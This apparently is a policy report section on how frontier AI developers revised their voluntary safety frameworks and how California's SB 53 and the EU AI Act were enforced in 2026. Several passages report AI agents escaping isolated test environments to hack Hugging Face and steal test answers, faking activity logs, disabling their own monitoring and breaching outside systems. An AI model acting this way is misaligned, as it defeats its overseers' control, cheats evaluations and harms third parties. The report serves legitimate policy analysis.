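Stelling and colleagues noticed that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without clear justification. Zhu set out to find how often this happened and whether readers could tell from what the companies published about the revisions.

Zhu compared twelve pairs of successive versions from seven companies. A commitment is any statement in which the company binds itself to a practice, from "we must" to "we may". Zhu recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or relocated each commitment from the older version. "Relocated" means that it survived only in another document or as a recommendation. Zhu also recorded new commitments, which brought the total to 710.

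Zhu counted a change as material if it altered who had to act, how firmly, what the commitment covered, what triggered it, what the company would disclose, or what would follow from a result. Rewording at the same strength didn't count. If a company tightened one part of a commitment and loosened another, Zhu counted the commitment as weakened.

Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own changelog or announcement would learn of the change. Microsoft, for instance, had promised to discuss improvements to its framework every six months, but in February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months. In its changelog, Microsoft mentioned "adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations", but not that reviews could now be half as frequent. Zhu therefore coded the change as partially announced. The strict count of unreported changes includes partially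 announced ones, while the lenient count includes only changes that the company didn't mention at all.

Claude, Anthropic's model, first coded all 710 rows, and Zhu reviewed 244 of them individually. Zhu then had Claude repeat the coding three times and re-examined the 249 rows on which any run disagreed. Two other versions of Claude served as second coders on a sample of 50 commitments. No human except Zhu, who also wrote the coding rules, coded anything independently.

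The second coders nearly always agreed with Zhu on whether a change was material and in which direction it went, but they agreed less on how well the company had reported it. Their agreement on reporting was about 0.6, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 even for tentative conclusions. Most disagreements were about whether a change had been announced or only partially announced.

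Anthropic came out worse than most, although using Claude to judge its policy might seem to favour the company. Excluding Anthropic's two revisions lowers the share of changes that loosened a commitment from 75% to 67%.

### What the revisions changed

The older versions of the frameworks contained 536 commitments. Companies weakened, removed or relocated 230 of these (43%), strengthened 14% and left the remaining 43% materially unchanged. The 230 made up 75% of the 306 commitments that changed materially. Companies also added 173 new commitments. If every addition counts as a strengthening, slightly more than half of all the material changes made the frameworks stronger. But this count treats all changes as equal, and a new promise to publish a report may not make up for a lost promise to delay a release.

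The table shows the eight revisions for which the company published some explanation. The last column uses the strict reading.

| Revision | Weakened, removed or relocated | Strengthened | New | Unreported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, October 2024 | 47 | 10 | 22 | 56% |
| OpenAI 2, April 2025 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 57% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0, September 2025 | 17 | 7 | 8 | 75% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 9 | 4 | 8 | 86% |
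| Anthropic 3.0, February 2026 | 56 | 4 | 26 | 67% |
| Meta 2, April 2026 | 11 | 13 | 57 | 67% |
| Google DeepMind 3.1, April 2026 | 6 | 10 | 11 | 48% |
| Naver 2.0, July 2026 | 11 | 4 | 9 | 71% |

Overall, 64% of the material changes in these revisions were unreported on the strict reading and 30% on the lenient one. The lenient figure is less stable, since it was 53% before Zhu re-examined the disputed rows. Both figures also depend on how finely one counts changes, because a company that loosens three sentences about the same safeguard and mentions it once can score badly on all three. When Zhu counted by section instead, the rates fell to 49% and 20%.

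The sample leaves out some of the best reporting. Anthropic published a marked-up comparison of the old and new text for five of its other revisions, which shows every change. xAI published no explanation for any of its four revisions, so it has no rate.

On the strict reading, companies left 70% of weakenings unreported, compared with 52% of strengthenings. On the lenient reading, the figures were 33% and 30%. Companies were thus about as likely to mention the subject of a weakening as the subject of a strengthening, but less likely to make clear how they had changed it.

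If decoupling were at work, companies would advertise what they add and say less about what they loosen. Zhu thinks decoupling fits better than simple oversight but doesn't infer that anyone meant to hide anything. Whoever writes a changelog may just be proud of the new parts. Zhu's method also compares only texts, so it can't show whether a company still follows a promise it deleted or ignores one it kept.

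#### Before and after California's law

Zhu split the eight revisions at 1 January 2026, when SB 53 began to require large developers to publish and justify material changes to their frameworks. Companies left 60% of changes unreported in the three earlier revisions and 67% in the five later ones. Across all twelve pairs, 78% of changes loosened a commitment before that date and 72% did after it.

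Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had any effect. The companies also differ, since Microsoft, Meta and Naver appear only in the later group. Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both. Anthropic's rate rose from 56% to 67%, while Google DeepMind's fell from 75% to 48%. Their combined rate barely changed, from 61% to 63%.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is the most instructive case because it was the first such policy published and the company has explained its changes at greatest length. The original version, issued in September 2023, made if-then commitments. If a model reached a certain capability, such as helping someone make a biological weapon, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards. If it couldn't put them in place in time, it would pause.

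Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) took effect on 24 February 2026 and ended that arrangement. It separates what the company will do whatever its competitors do from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse as its own commitment, but security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing a model became a recommendation. Zhu found that, of the 69 commitments in version 2.2, Anthropic weakened, removed or relocated 56, strengthened four and kept nine.

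Anthropic still promises to delay development if it has a clear lead and can't make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or if all its relevant competitors have strong safety measures and it needs time to match them. It makes no such promise if rivals are close behind and careless, which is the situation the company fears.

#### Anthropic's reasons

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the change. First, its test results were ambiguous. Models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but it couldn't show that it was high either. Second, governments had shifted their focus from safety to competitiveness. Third, the company might find it impossible to achieve the safeguards for more capable models alone.

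Voluntary safety commitments face a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the one that paused loses its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead", in remarks reprinted in NDTV's *Anthropic Drops Its Core Safety Pledge Amid Deadline Threat From US Government*.

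Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gives another reason for it in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He writes that declaring a model to have crossed one of the higher thresholds could have been extremely damaging to Anthropic, because the old policy would then have required a pause or slowdown. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that models lacked the relevant abilities. He doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls, but outsiders can't check this. His argument applies to some extent to all self-imposed rules, because the company that would be harmed by a bad test result also interprets the test.

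In the same week as the revision, the US defence secretary gave Anthropic a deadline to open its technology to unrestricted military use. Nothing shows that this influenced the new policy, and Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change for about a year.

#### The critics and the reply

Some critics objected that people had relied on the old promise. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic was basically giving up on hard commitments. In a follow-up post, he called the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments".

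Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers didn't follow. He accepts that people could easily get the impression that the promise was binding, and that the company is responsible for this. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, found the exception to the promise to pause in a footnote. In the first version of the policy, it covered only an extreme emergency. Anthropic broadened it in the second version to any case in which a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards, so the promise was weaker than it looked well before 2026.

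Williams and Freund, of the research institute GovAI, began with a negative view of the revision and became more positive. They think admitting a constraint is better than retaining a promise the company won't keep. They also value the new Risk Reports, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months and which cover some models it uses only internally. They worry mainly that other companies will cite the change as an excuse and that Anthropic still largely assesses its own work. An outside reviewer has to examine a report only if it covers a model above a very high threshold and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

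The company also replaced some firm requirements with a public list of non-binding goals. One goal was to build an automated system that could find ways around its safeguards at least as well as all the outside participants in its bug bounty programme. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that it finished in October 2026, almost three months early. This is some evidence for setting realistic goals, although Anthropic chose the goal and judged the result.

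#### OpenAI's revision

OpenAI loosened an even larger share of the existing commitments it changed, weakening or removing 30 of the 32 it altered in April 2025. One was a promise to keep enabling outside researchers and governments to test its models. The new version offers third-party evaluation at OpenAI's discretion, a change OpenAI left out of its twelve-point changelog. It did announce that it might adjust its safeguards if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable ones. This made OpenAI's safeguards depend on competitors ten months before Anthropic's version 3.0, with much less public argument.

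Google DeepMind and Meta, however, each strengthened more commitments than they loosened in their April 2026 updates, though Meta replaced "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for models in its high-risk category.

### Staff, computing power and testing time

Safety frameworks are easier to study than budgets, and evidence on resources comes mostly from company insiders and the press. The best example of a voluntary commitment that changed how a company used its resources is Anthropic's work on jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting around a model's safeguards. Karnofsky writes that researchers prioritised filters for dangerous biological and chemical content largely because Anthropic's voluntary safety policy created pressure to do so. The policy also helped him and others get contributions from teams with other priorities. Anthropic deployed the resulting safeguards in May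 2025. Karnofsky had an interest in showing that the policy worked, but he admits he isn't sure the effort was worthwhile, which makes his account more credible.

In July 2023, OpenAI promised a new team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years, for research on controlling AI far more capable than people. It disbanded the team in May 2024. Fortune reported that month, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received anything close to the promised amount.

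At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four large developers agreed to let testers examine their models before release. By late April 2024, three of them had not yet given the UK's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024). Testing time is hard to verify. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for some safety tests from months to days. OpenAI answered that it had made testing more efficient, partly through automation, so the shorter tests could reflect either less care or better tools.

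Williams and Freund suggest that Anthropic could commit to a minimum level of staff or investment for its safety goals. This would be easier to audit than most of what the frameworks contain, but version 3.0 does not include such a commitment.

### Erosion or correction?

One explanation for the loosening is that companies made demanding promises when they were easy to keep, then weakened them as they became harder to keep, because nobody could enforce them. The other is that companies wrote the first versions knowing little about what tests could show or what safeguards would require, and fixed their mistakes as they learned.

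The timing of Anthropic's policy change is consistent with an erosion of its commitments. Karnofsky writes that the company's leadership saw a reasonable chance of reaching the higher thresholds within two years, and that he saw no plausible way to meet the requirements by then without a pause or something close to it. Anthropic changed the policy before it had to choose between pausing and failing to meet the requirements. But a company that wanted to correct an unworkable rule would also have done so at about that time, since few people study a requirement closely until it is about to apply.

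The direction of the changes is stronger evidence for erosion. If companies had simply been ignorant in 2023, they should have found some promises too weak and others too strict, but they loosened three for every one they tightened. The correction view can partly explain this, because Karnofsky says the early goals came from abstract ideas of what would keep risk low, without much regard for what was achievable. The 173 additions are also some evidence against erosion.

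Anthropic's recent conduct fits better with the view that loosening its policy was a correction. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026, nine months after dropping its promise to pause, the company announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up. A company that had loosened its policy only to move faster would have had little reason to do this. However, the pause covers releases but not development, and Anthropic chose when to start it and can choose when to end it. In an essay the same month, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, chief executive Amodei (2026) still called pausing development "infeasible and undesirable" and proposed legislation to slow the whole industry.

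His proposal brings the two explanations closer together. If Anthropic gave up its unilateral promise because its competitors weren't bound by one, a law covering all of them would have removed that reason, much as the law does in Laufer and colleagues' model. The lack of enforcement would then be a cause of the change, even if the change was sensible. But competition can't explain everything that Anthropic dropped. In version 2.2, it promised to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. It dropped that promise in version 3.0 without mentioning the removal, although keeping a list would hardly have helped a rival.

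## What changed at frontier developers when legal duties took effect?

Frontier developers wrote new compliance documents when safety duties became law, but their most visible changes in conduct in 2026 came after a hack. By early December 2026 there was no public record of a fine under either of the two main laws, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act.

### What the laws require

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the year before have heavier duties. They must write, publish and follow a safety framework and review it every year. If they make a material change, they must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. The law does not define "material" (DLA Piper, 2025), so the developer initially decides whether a change needs explaining.

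When a large developer releases a model, it must summarise its risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators. Normally every three months, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of catastrophic risks from using its models internally. Employees who work on these risks can report dangers or breaches to the attorney general, and the company may not punish them for it.

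Only the attorney general can sue, for up to $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of a large developer's yearly revenue. Legislators set no standard for how safe a model must be. According to a California State Assembly analysis, the bill only requires developers to explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks. Because the state can punish a company for breaking its own promises, a precise promise carries more legal risk than a vague one, and a cautious lawyer might advise promising less.

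The EU's safety duties apply to the most capable general-purpose models, and the AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of them. Providers of these models must address risks such as weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). The Code of Practice describes how to do this. Its signatories must give their frameworks to the AI Office, whereas California requires developers to publish theirs, as Stelling and colleagues note.

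| | California's SB 53 | EU duties for the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Applies from | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2025 |
| Punishable from | 1 January 2026 | 2 August 2026 |
| Review of the framework | Every year | Every year, under the Code |
| Changes to the framework | Published with a justification within 30 days | Changelog and notice to the AI Office, under the Code |
| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report without undue delay |
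| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### What companies did around each date

*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI signed the Code. Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. But signing is a poor measure of effort, since Meta added more new commitments to its framework in April 2026 than any other developer Zhu studied.

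*Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents providers, describes supervision as very cooperative in the year before the Commission could impose fines. Outsiders can easily check whether a company has published the required summary of its training content. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that when the year ended, more than 30 companies had neither published a summary nor joined the AI Office's informal talks. Deterrence theory predicts that companies will neglect a duty that carries no fine. But the Act gives models already on the market in August 2025 two more years to comply, so some of these companies may not have been late.

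A separate California law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on the same day as SB 53. OpenAI and Anthropic published the summaries the law requires. xAI sued to block it, arguing that it forced the company to reveal trade secrets and violated its freedom of speech. Sokhansanj, a legal commentator, warns that developers could use the same arguments against other transparency laws.

Some changes to safety frameworks coincided with the legal dates. For example, xAI published the final version of its framework in the month the EU duties began. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that several developers added sections on harmful manipulation and misalignment to their frameworks in 2025. The Code may have prompted some of these additions, since it covers manipulation.

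Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect, and has issued newer versions since. The company said that much of the document reflected practices it had followed for years, and that its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain a separate, voluntary policy. Two months after publishing the first version of the framework, it dropped its promise to pause from the voluntary policy. SB 53 penalizes a developer for breaking its own framework, so keeping two documents lets a company choose which promises it can be penalized for breaking. A court might not accept the separation, because the law defines a framework as documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and both documents fit that definition.

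Microsoft switched from six-monthly to yearly reviews, the interval that both SB 53 and the Code require, which suggests that a legal minimum can also lead a company to weaken a voluntary commitment.

Reports on new models may also have become more complete, but outsiders can't easily tell, because SB 53 lets developers put the required information in the system cards that many of them already published.

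### An accusation and a hack in California

The first prominent accusation under SB 53 came within six weeks of the law taking effect. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged OpenAI had released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the company's own framework required. The framework calls for protection against deception and sabotage when a model poses a high cybersecurity risk, as this one did. OpenAI admitted that the wording was ambiguous but said the group had misread it, and that the extra safeguards are necessary only if the model can also work independently for long periods. The attorney general has announced no action over the complaint. To win such a case, the state would first have to prove what the ambiguous wording meant.

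California also began without a finished reporting system. In February the Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) still offered only contact details for reporting incidents, according to Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead*. It now has an online portal.

A more serious case followed in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped their isolated environment during an internal cybersecurity test, reached the internet and hacked Hugging Face to steal the test's answers. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local. At a hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the hack "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53.

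The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two cover theft of a model and loss of control over it, but only when they lead to death or bodily injury. A third requires harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth, which comes closest to the hack, covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour and materially raises catastrophic risk. A stricter official could have argued that the incident qualified, because the research nonprofit METR found that the agents had faked parts of their activity logs, and the test was meant to measure hacking rather than deception. The official would also have had to show that the deception materially raised catastrophic risk.

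California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September and served a subpoena at the end of the month. On 16 November he sued OpenAI, alleging that it had knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). The title page of the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Bonta still accuses OpenAI of breaking its own policies and misleading the public about its safeguards, which is much like the conduct SB 53 was written to punish.

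The older laws give the state stronger remedies. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* reports that Bonta wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. He would have to prove 200 violations against each of the two OpenAI entities to reach the $1 million maximum for one violation of SB 53. But he is also asking the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits, whereas SB 53 provides only a fine when a developer breaks its framework. Other states turned to older laws too. A coalition of attorneys general wrote to OpenAI on 4 August (Iowa Department of Justice, 2026), arguing that the company may have violated consumer protection and privacy laws (Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*).

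OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). No court has ruled on the claims.

### Questions from Brussels

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month of gaining its powers, on 24 August according to Mätzler and on 29 August according to Mondaq. One set covered safety, independent evaluations and monitoring after release. The Commission has not named the recipients but reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. The other set went to the more than 30 companies without training summaries. Providers risk fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. If the answers are insufficient, the Office can evaluate a model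 itself, and the Commission can also restrict a model's market access (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

No corrective order or fine had become public by early December. In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam said he expected corrective orders to outnumber large fines in the first year. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, which had urged the Commission to use its powers early, told Soares that the first three to six months would probably set the tone for years. Experience with the GDPR supports her concern, since websites began adding back vendors they had dropped within weeks of a deadline that brought no fines.

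Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's work on the Act, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face hack from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The duty to report serious incidents already applied in July, but the Commission could not yet fine anyone for ignoring it. It is also unclear whether the hack did enough harm to count as a serious incident under the Act.

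### Why the incidents became public

No developer is known to have disclosed an incident in 2026 because SB 53 or the AI Act required it. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face hack on 21 July, but according to the complaint it had learned of the attack from Hugging Face, so it could hardly have kept it secret. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three Claude models had breached real organisations during cybersecurity tests, because supposedly isolated environments were connected to the internet. Meta reported similar cases. Anthropic's and Meta's disclosures look more voluntary, although OpenAI's announcement had made silence riskier and the Commission's power to impose fines was about to take effect.

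The affected organisations or the public learned of other cases late. Reuters revealed that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a German website in May. In June an OpenAI agent gained access to an Australian Medicare data portal, but the Australian government did not find out until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). SB 53 and the AI Act direct incident reports to Californian and European authorities, so neither clearly obliged OpenAI to warn Australia. In late September, while Bonta was investigating, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had also interacted unexpectedly with websites of the SEC and the US Census Bureau.

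Legal demands seem to have produced more information than voluntary disclosure did. By 16 October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). A month later Bonta revealed that the company had told his office it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If both figures count the same kind of event, OpenAI had published fewer than a quarter of them. The figures may not be comparable, because losing control of an agent in a test need not affect anyone outside the company. The subpoena also had limits, as Bonta complains that OpenAI gave him mostly public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

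OpenAI also chose what outsiders could investigate. It invited METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, to study the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had noticed irregularities in May, but it restricted the nonprofits to 18 days of activity from late June. They also agreed not to assess OpenAI's safeguards or its response. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required yearly outside audits.

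In October OpenAI reported that agents working inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable their monitoring. This is closer to SB 53's fourth category than the hack was, because it happened during ordinary work rather than in a test. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI reported it to the state, because incident reports are exempt from public records requests and the state will publish only anonymised summaries, starting in 2027. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the state Assembly's privacy committee, said in August that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

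The hack did change OpenAI's behavior. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. It also asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training, a year after lobbying against the bill. An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.

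### How long the pressure might last

Developers have reason to expect both more state regulation and a federal attempt to remove it. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act, a similar law on frontier models, in December 2025. Under the version she agreed on with legislators, its duties begin in January 2027, and developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. OpenAI has supported New York's law and a similar one in Illinois.

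In September 2026, California also passed two laws on AI auditors, which require auditors to register from 2029 and let the state accredit some of them. Developers still do not need an audit, but an audit can reduce their legal liability, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*. Governor Newsom then ordered officials to speed up the work and to consider placing independent verifiers inside frontier companies.

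On 11 December 2025, three weeks before SB 53 took effect, President Trump signed an order against state regulation of AI, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Author of California AI Legislation Calls Trump Executive Order 'Outrageous'* (2026). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Congress has not agreed on a federal law to replace the states' rules. Bonta has opposed three federal attempts to stop states from regulating AI, according to the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). If Congress did override the states, SB 53 would yield, because its text excludes anything that federal law pre-empts.

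Federal pressure also remains. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* reports that on 29 September Trump and the leaders of the largest AI companies signed a voluntary accord committing the companies to "robust internal controls". Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* describes reports that the Federal Trade Commission would probably escalate an inquiry into OpenAI and other developers.

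OpenAI also has duties that might survive if Congress overrode SB 53. When it restructured in 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware obtained 20 concessions, according to the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026). One requires directors to consider only the company's mission when making safety and security decisions.

### Do the laws only write down what companies already did?

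California's legislators partly accepted this view, writing in SB 53 that major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice but that not all of them reported consistently enough. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the Reason Foundation, a think tank that favours light regulation, counts it as a strength that the law fits existing standards and leaves companies free to experiment. On this view, SB 53 should change little at careful companies and mainly affect laggards.

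Supporters can answer that even a law that copies current practice makes that practice harder to abandon. A large developer now risks a penalty if it withdraws its framework, ignores it or misleads the public about following it. No developer in Zhu's collection is known to have withdrawn its framework since January 2026, but none is known to have done so before the law either, so this is weak evidence that the law is preventing withdrawals.

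SB 53 has not stopped developers from loosening their promises, since it lets them change almost anything if they publish a reason. Among the few revisions Zhu compared, those made after the law took effect were no more transparent than earlier ones. Anthropic explained its February revision at length, but it had also explained changes before any law required it to. Under the Code, companies send their changelogs to the AI Office, so outsiders can't tell whether companies explain their changes better in them.

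The confidential summaries on internal use and the protection for whistleblowers went furthest beyond existing practice. Both could give officials information that companies would not publish. Internal use matters because the Hugging Face agents were running on models in internal testing. Starting in 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised yearly report on what employees disclose, which will give the first public sign of whether they use the new protection.

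## What keeps safety work going when no regulator is pressing?

Customers, courts, insurers, competitors and its own staff can all press a company to manage AI risk, as can a serious accident for a while. Most of the evidence on how well these pressures work comes from nuclear power and coal mining. Both industries had a regulator throughout, so it is hard to tell what the other pressures would achieve alone.

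### Customers

Large companies often send a software seller questions about security and legal compliance before they sign or renew a contract. Sharma argues in *The EU AI Act deadline moved, vendor questionnaires will not* that many sellers outside the EU will get their first serious questions about the AI Act from customers, before any regulator asks. Legislators postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems, but contracts still come up for renewal. A seller of hiring software whose biggest contract ends in March 2027 may have to show the customer its test results nine months before the law requires them.

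This can change whether waiting pays. In the earlier example, the seller saved about €240,000 by delaying €2 million of compliance spending by 16 months. If being unable to answer the questions would lose it three customers, each worth €100,000 in profit, the €300,000 loss would exceed that saving, and the seller would do better to continue the work.

Sharma, who founded a consultancy, predicts this pressure but does not measure it. Customers mainly ask about risks to themselves. A bank wants to know whether hiring software will leak data or get the bank fined, but has less reason to ask about applicants who will never learn why they were rejected. It will probably read the seller's documents without running its own tests, so a well-written policy may be enough to satisfy it. Some customers ask only because they expect to have duties under the AI Act too, and another postponement would make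 them less insistent.

### Courts and investors

People can sue over harm whether or not an AI rule has taken effect. California relied on older laws when it sued OpenAI in November 2026. Investors can also sue a company that misled them, but the risk of such suits encourages accurate public statements rather than more safety work.

Liability for the harm itself affects conduct more directly. Gowrisankaran, He and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, Safety, and Regulation in Underground Coal Mining*, cite research finding that tougher liability rules led to fewer well blowouts in the American oil industry, apparently because some producers closed. Similar rules might improve hiring software mostly by driving small sellers out of the market.

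Legislators often limit liability. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling explained that a 1990 law capped an offshore company's damages at $75 million, apart from clean-up costs. The 2010 spill in the Gulf of Mexico cost tens of billions of dollars. Congress considered raising the cap, but the effort stalled because small producers feared they couldn't afford the insurance.

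The cap doesn't apply if the company was grossly negligent or broke an applicable regulation. A company can't break a regulation that hasn't started to apply, so postponing a rule can also weaken lawsuits. The EU's delay could weaken cases in which the victim would have relied on a breach of the AI Act.

### Insurers

An insurer that pays for accidents has a reason to prevent them. It can charge careful customers less, require audits or refuse to cover a company that skips a safety measure. But a company that knows someone else will pay may take less care, which economists call moral hazard. Whether insurance makes companies safer depends on which effect is larger.

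Suppose a company faces a 1% chance each year of an accident that would cost other people €100 million, and a safeguard costing €300,000 a year would halve that chance. The safeguard would prevent €500,000 of expected harm a year, so it is worth having. But if the company owns only €20 million, it can't lose more than that. The safeguard would save the company only €100,000 a year, so the company doesn't buy it.

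An insurer covering the full €100 million would save €500,000 a year from the safeguard. It can offer a discount of that size for using the safeguard, and the company would then buy it. If the insurer can't check whether the safeguard is in use, it can't offer the discount, and the company has less reason to be careful than it had without insurance. The law would have to require this insurance, because the premium would be about €1 million and the company's own expected loss is only €200,000.

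*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) applies this reasoning to frontier developers. Trout works for an AI insurance company, which did not fund the research. He argues that insurance helps least with everyday errors, such as a chatbot's false answers, because customers already punish those. It could help most with catastrophes that harm people who never bought the product. Yet existing policies almost certainly exclude many of these, including warlike acts, radiological harm and the failure of critical infrastructure.

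Even a willing insurer couldn't cover a very large disaster. Trout estimates that the most coverage any company can buy is about $20 billion. When he wrote, a bill of that size could have bankrupted some start-ups, but Alphabet or Microsoft could have paid it. So the standard argument for compulsory insurance, that companies can't pay for the harm they do, hardly applies to the largest developers.

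Trout still sees a use for insurers because developers have other reasons to neglect catastrophic risk. They are racing for customers, and much of the benefit of their safety research goes to rivals. But insurers also compete, and some have underpriced risks to win business or encouraged customers to tick boxes and hide information. Trout proposes a legal requirement to insure against catastrophic risks only, designed to encourage developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by the companies it covers. A developer could not meet the requirement with an insurer it had set up just for itself. A mutual would still have to price disasters that have never happened, and its safety conditions could lock developers into today's methods for years.

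### Competitors

American electricity companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island plant. Rees recounts in *Hostages of Each Other* that before the accident each company had behaved like an "island unto itself". Afterwards, the companies understood that an accident at one plant could ruin all of them.

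The oil spill commission studied INPO as a possible model for offshore drilling and described how it worked around 2010. Every two years, a team of about 20 people spent two weeks at each of the country's 66 nuclear sites. A third of the team were permanent inspectors, and the rest were on loan from other companies. INPO graded each site from 1 to 5. Once a year, its president gathered the 26 chief executives in a private room and told them every site's grade. An executive whose site got a 4 had to explain it on the spot, and a 5 meant a shutdown.

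Sites with top grades also paid less for insurance from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual that covers damage to the plants. The rating agency AM Best says NEIL underwrites essentially all property insurance for American nuclear utilities (quoted in Captive International, *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed*, 2024). A company that left INPO would have had trouble finding cover elsewhere, and none had left by the time of the commission's report.

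NEIL, the mutual company that insures US nuclear plants against property damage, shares the public's interest in safety because a meltdown destroys the plant as well as endangering the neighbours. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), a 1957 law caps the plant owners' liability to those neighbours at the most insurance the industry can buy. An insurer's interests would match the public's less closely for AI, since a model that helps someone attack a hospital does no damage to its developer's property.

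INPO also depended on the government regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). From December 1984, INPO reported serious problems at the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania, where inspectors found employees asleep on the job. It sent letters and scheduled more inspections, but the plant closed only when the NRC ordered it to. INPO then criticised the owner's recovery plan so harshly that several executives lost their jobs. In the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, INPO says it still makes sure the NRC learns of any breach a company has failed to report.

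Nuclear safety improved a great deal in the decades after 1979. Collective radiation accident rates fell to a sixth of their 1980s level, according to the commission. It is uncertain how much of the improvement INPO caused, because the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island. Gowrisankaran and colleagues also cite research finding that electricity market reforms made nuclear plants safer and more efficient.

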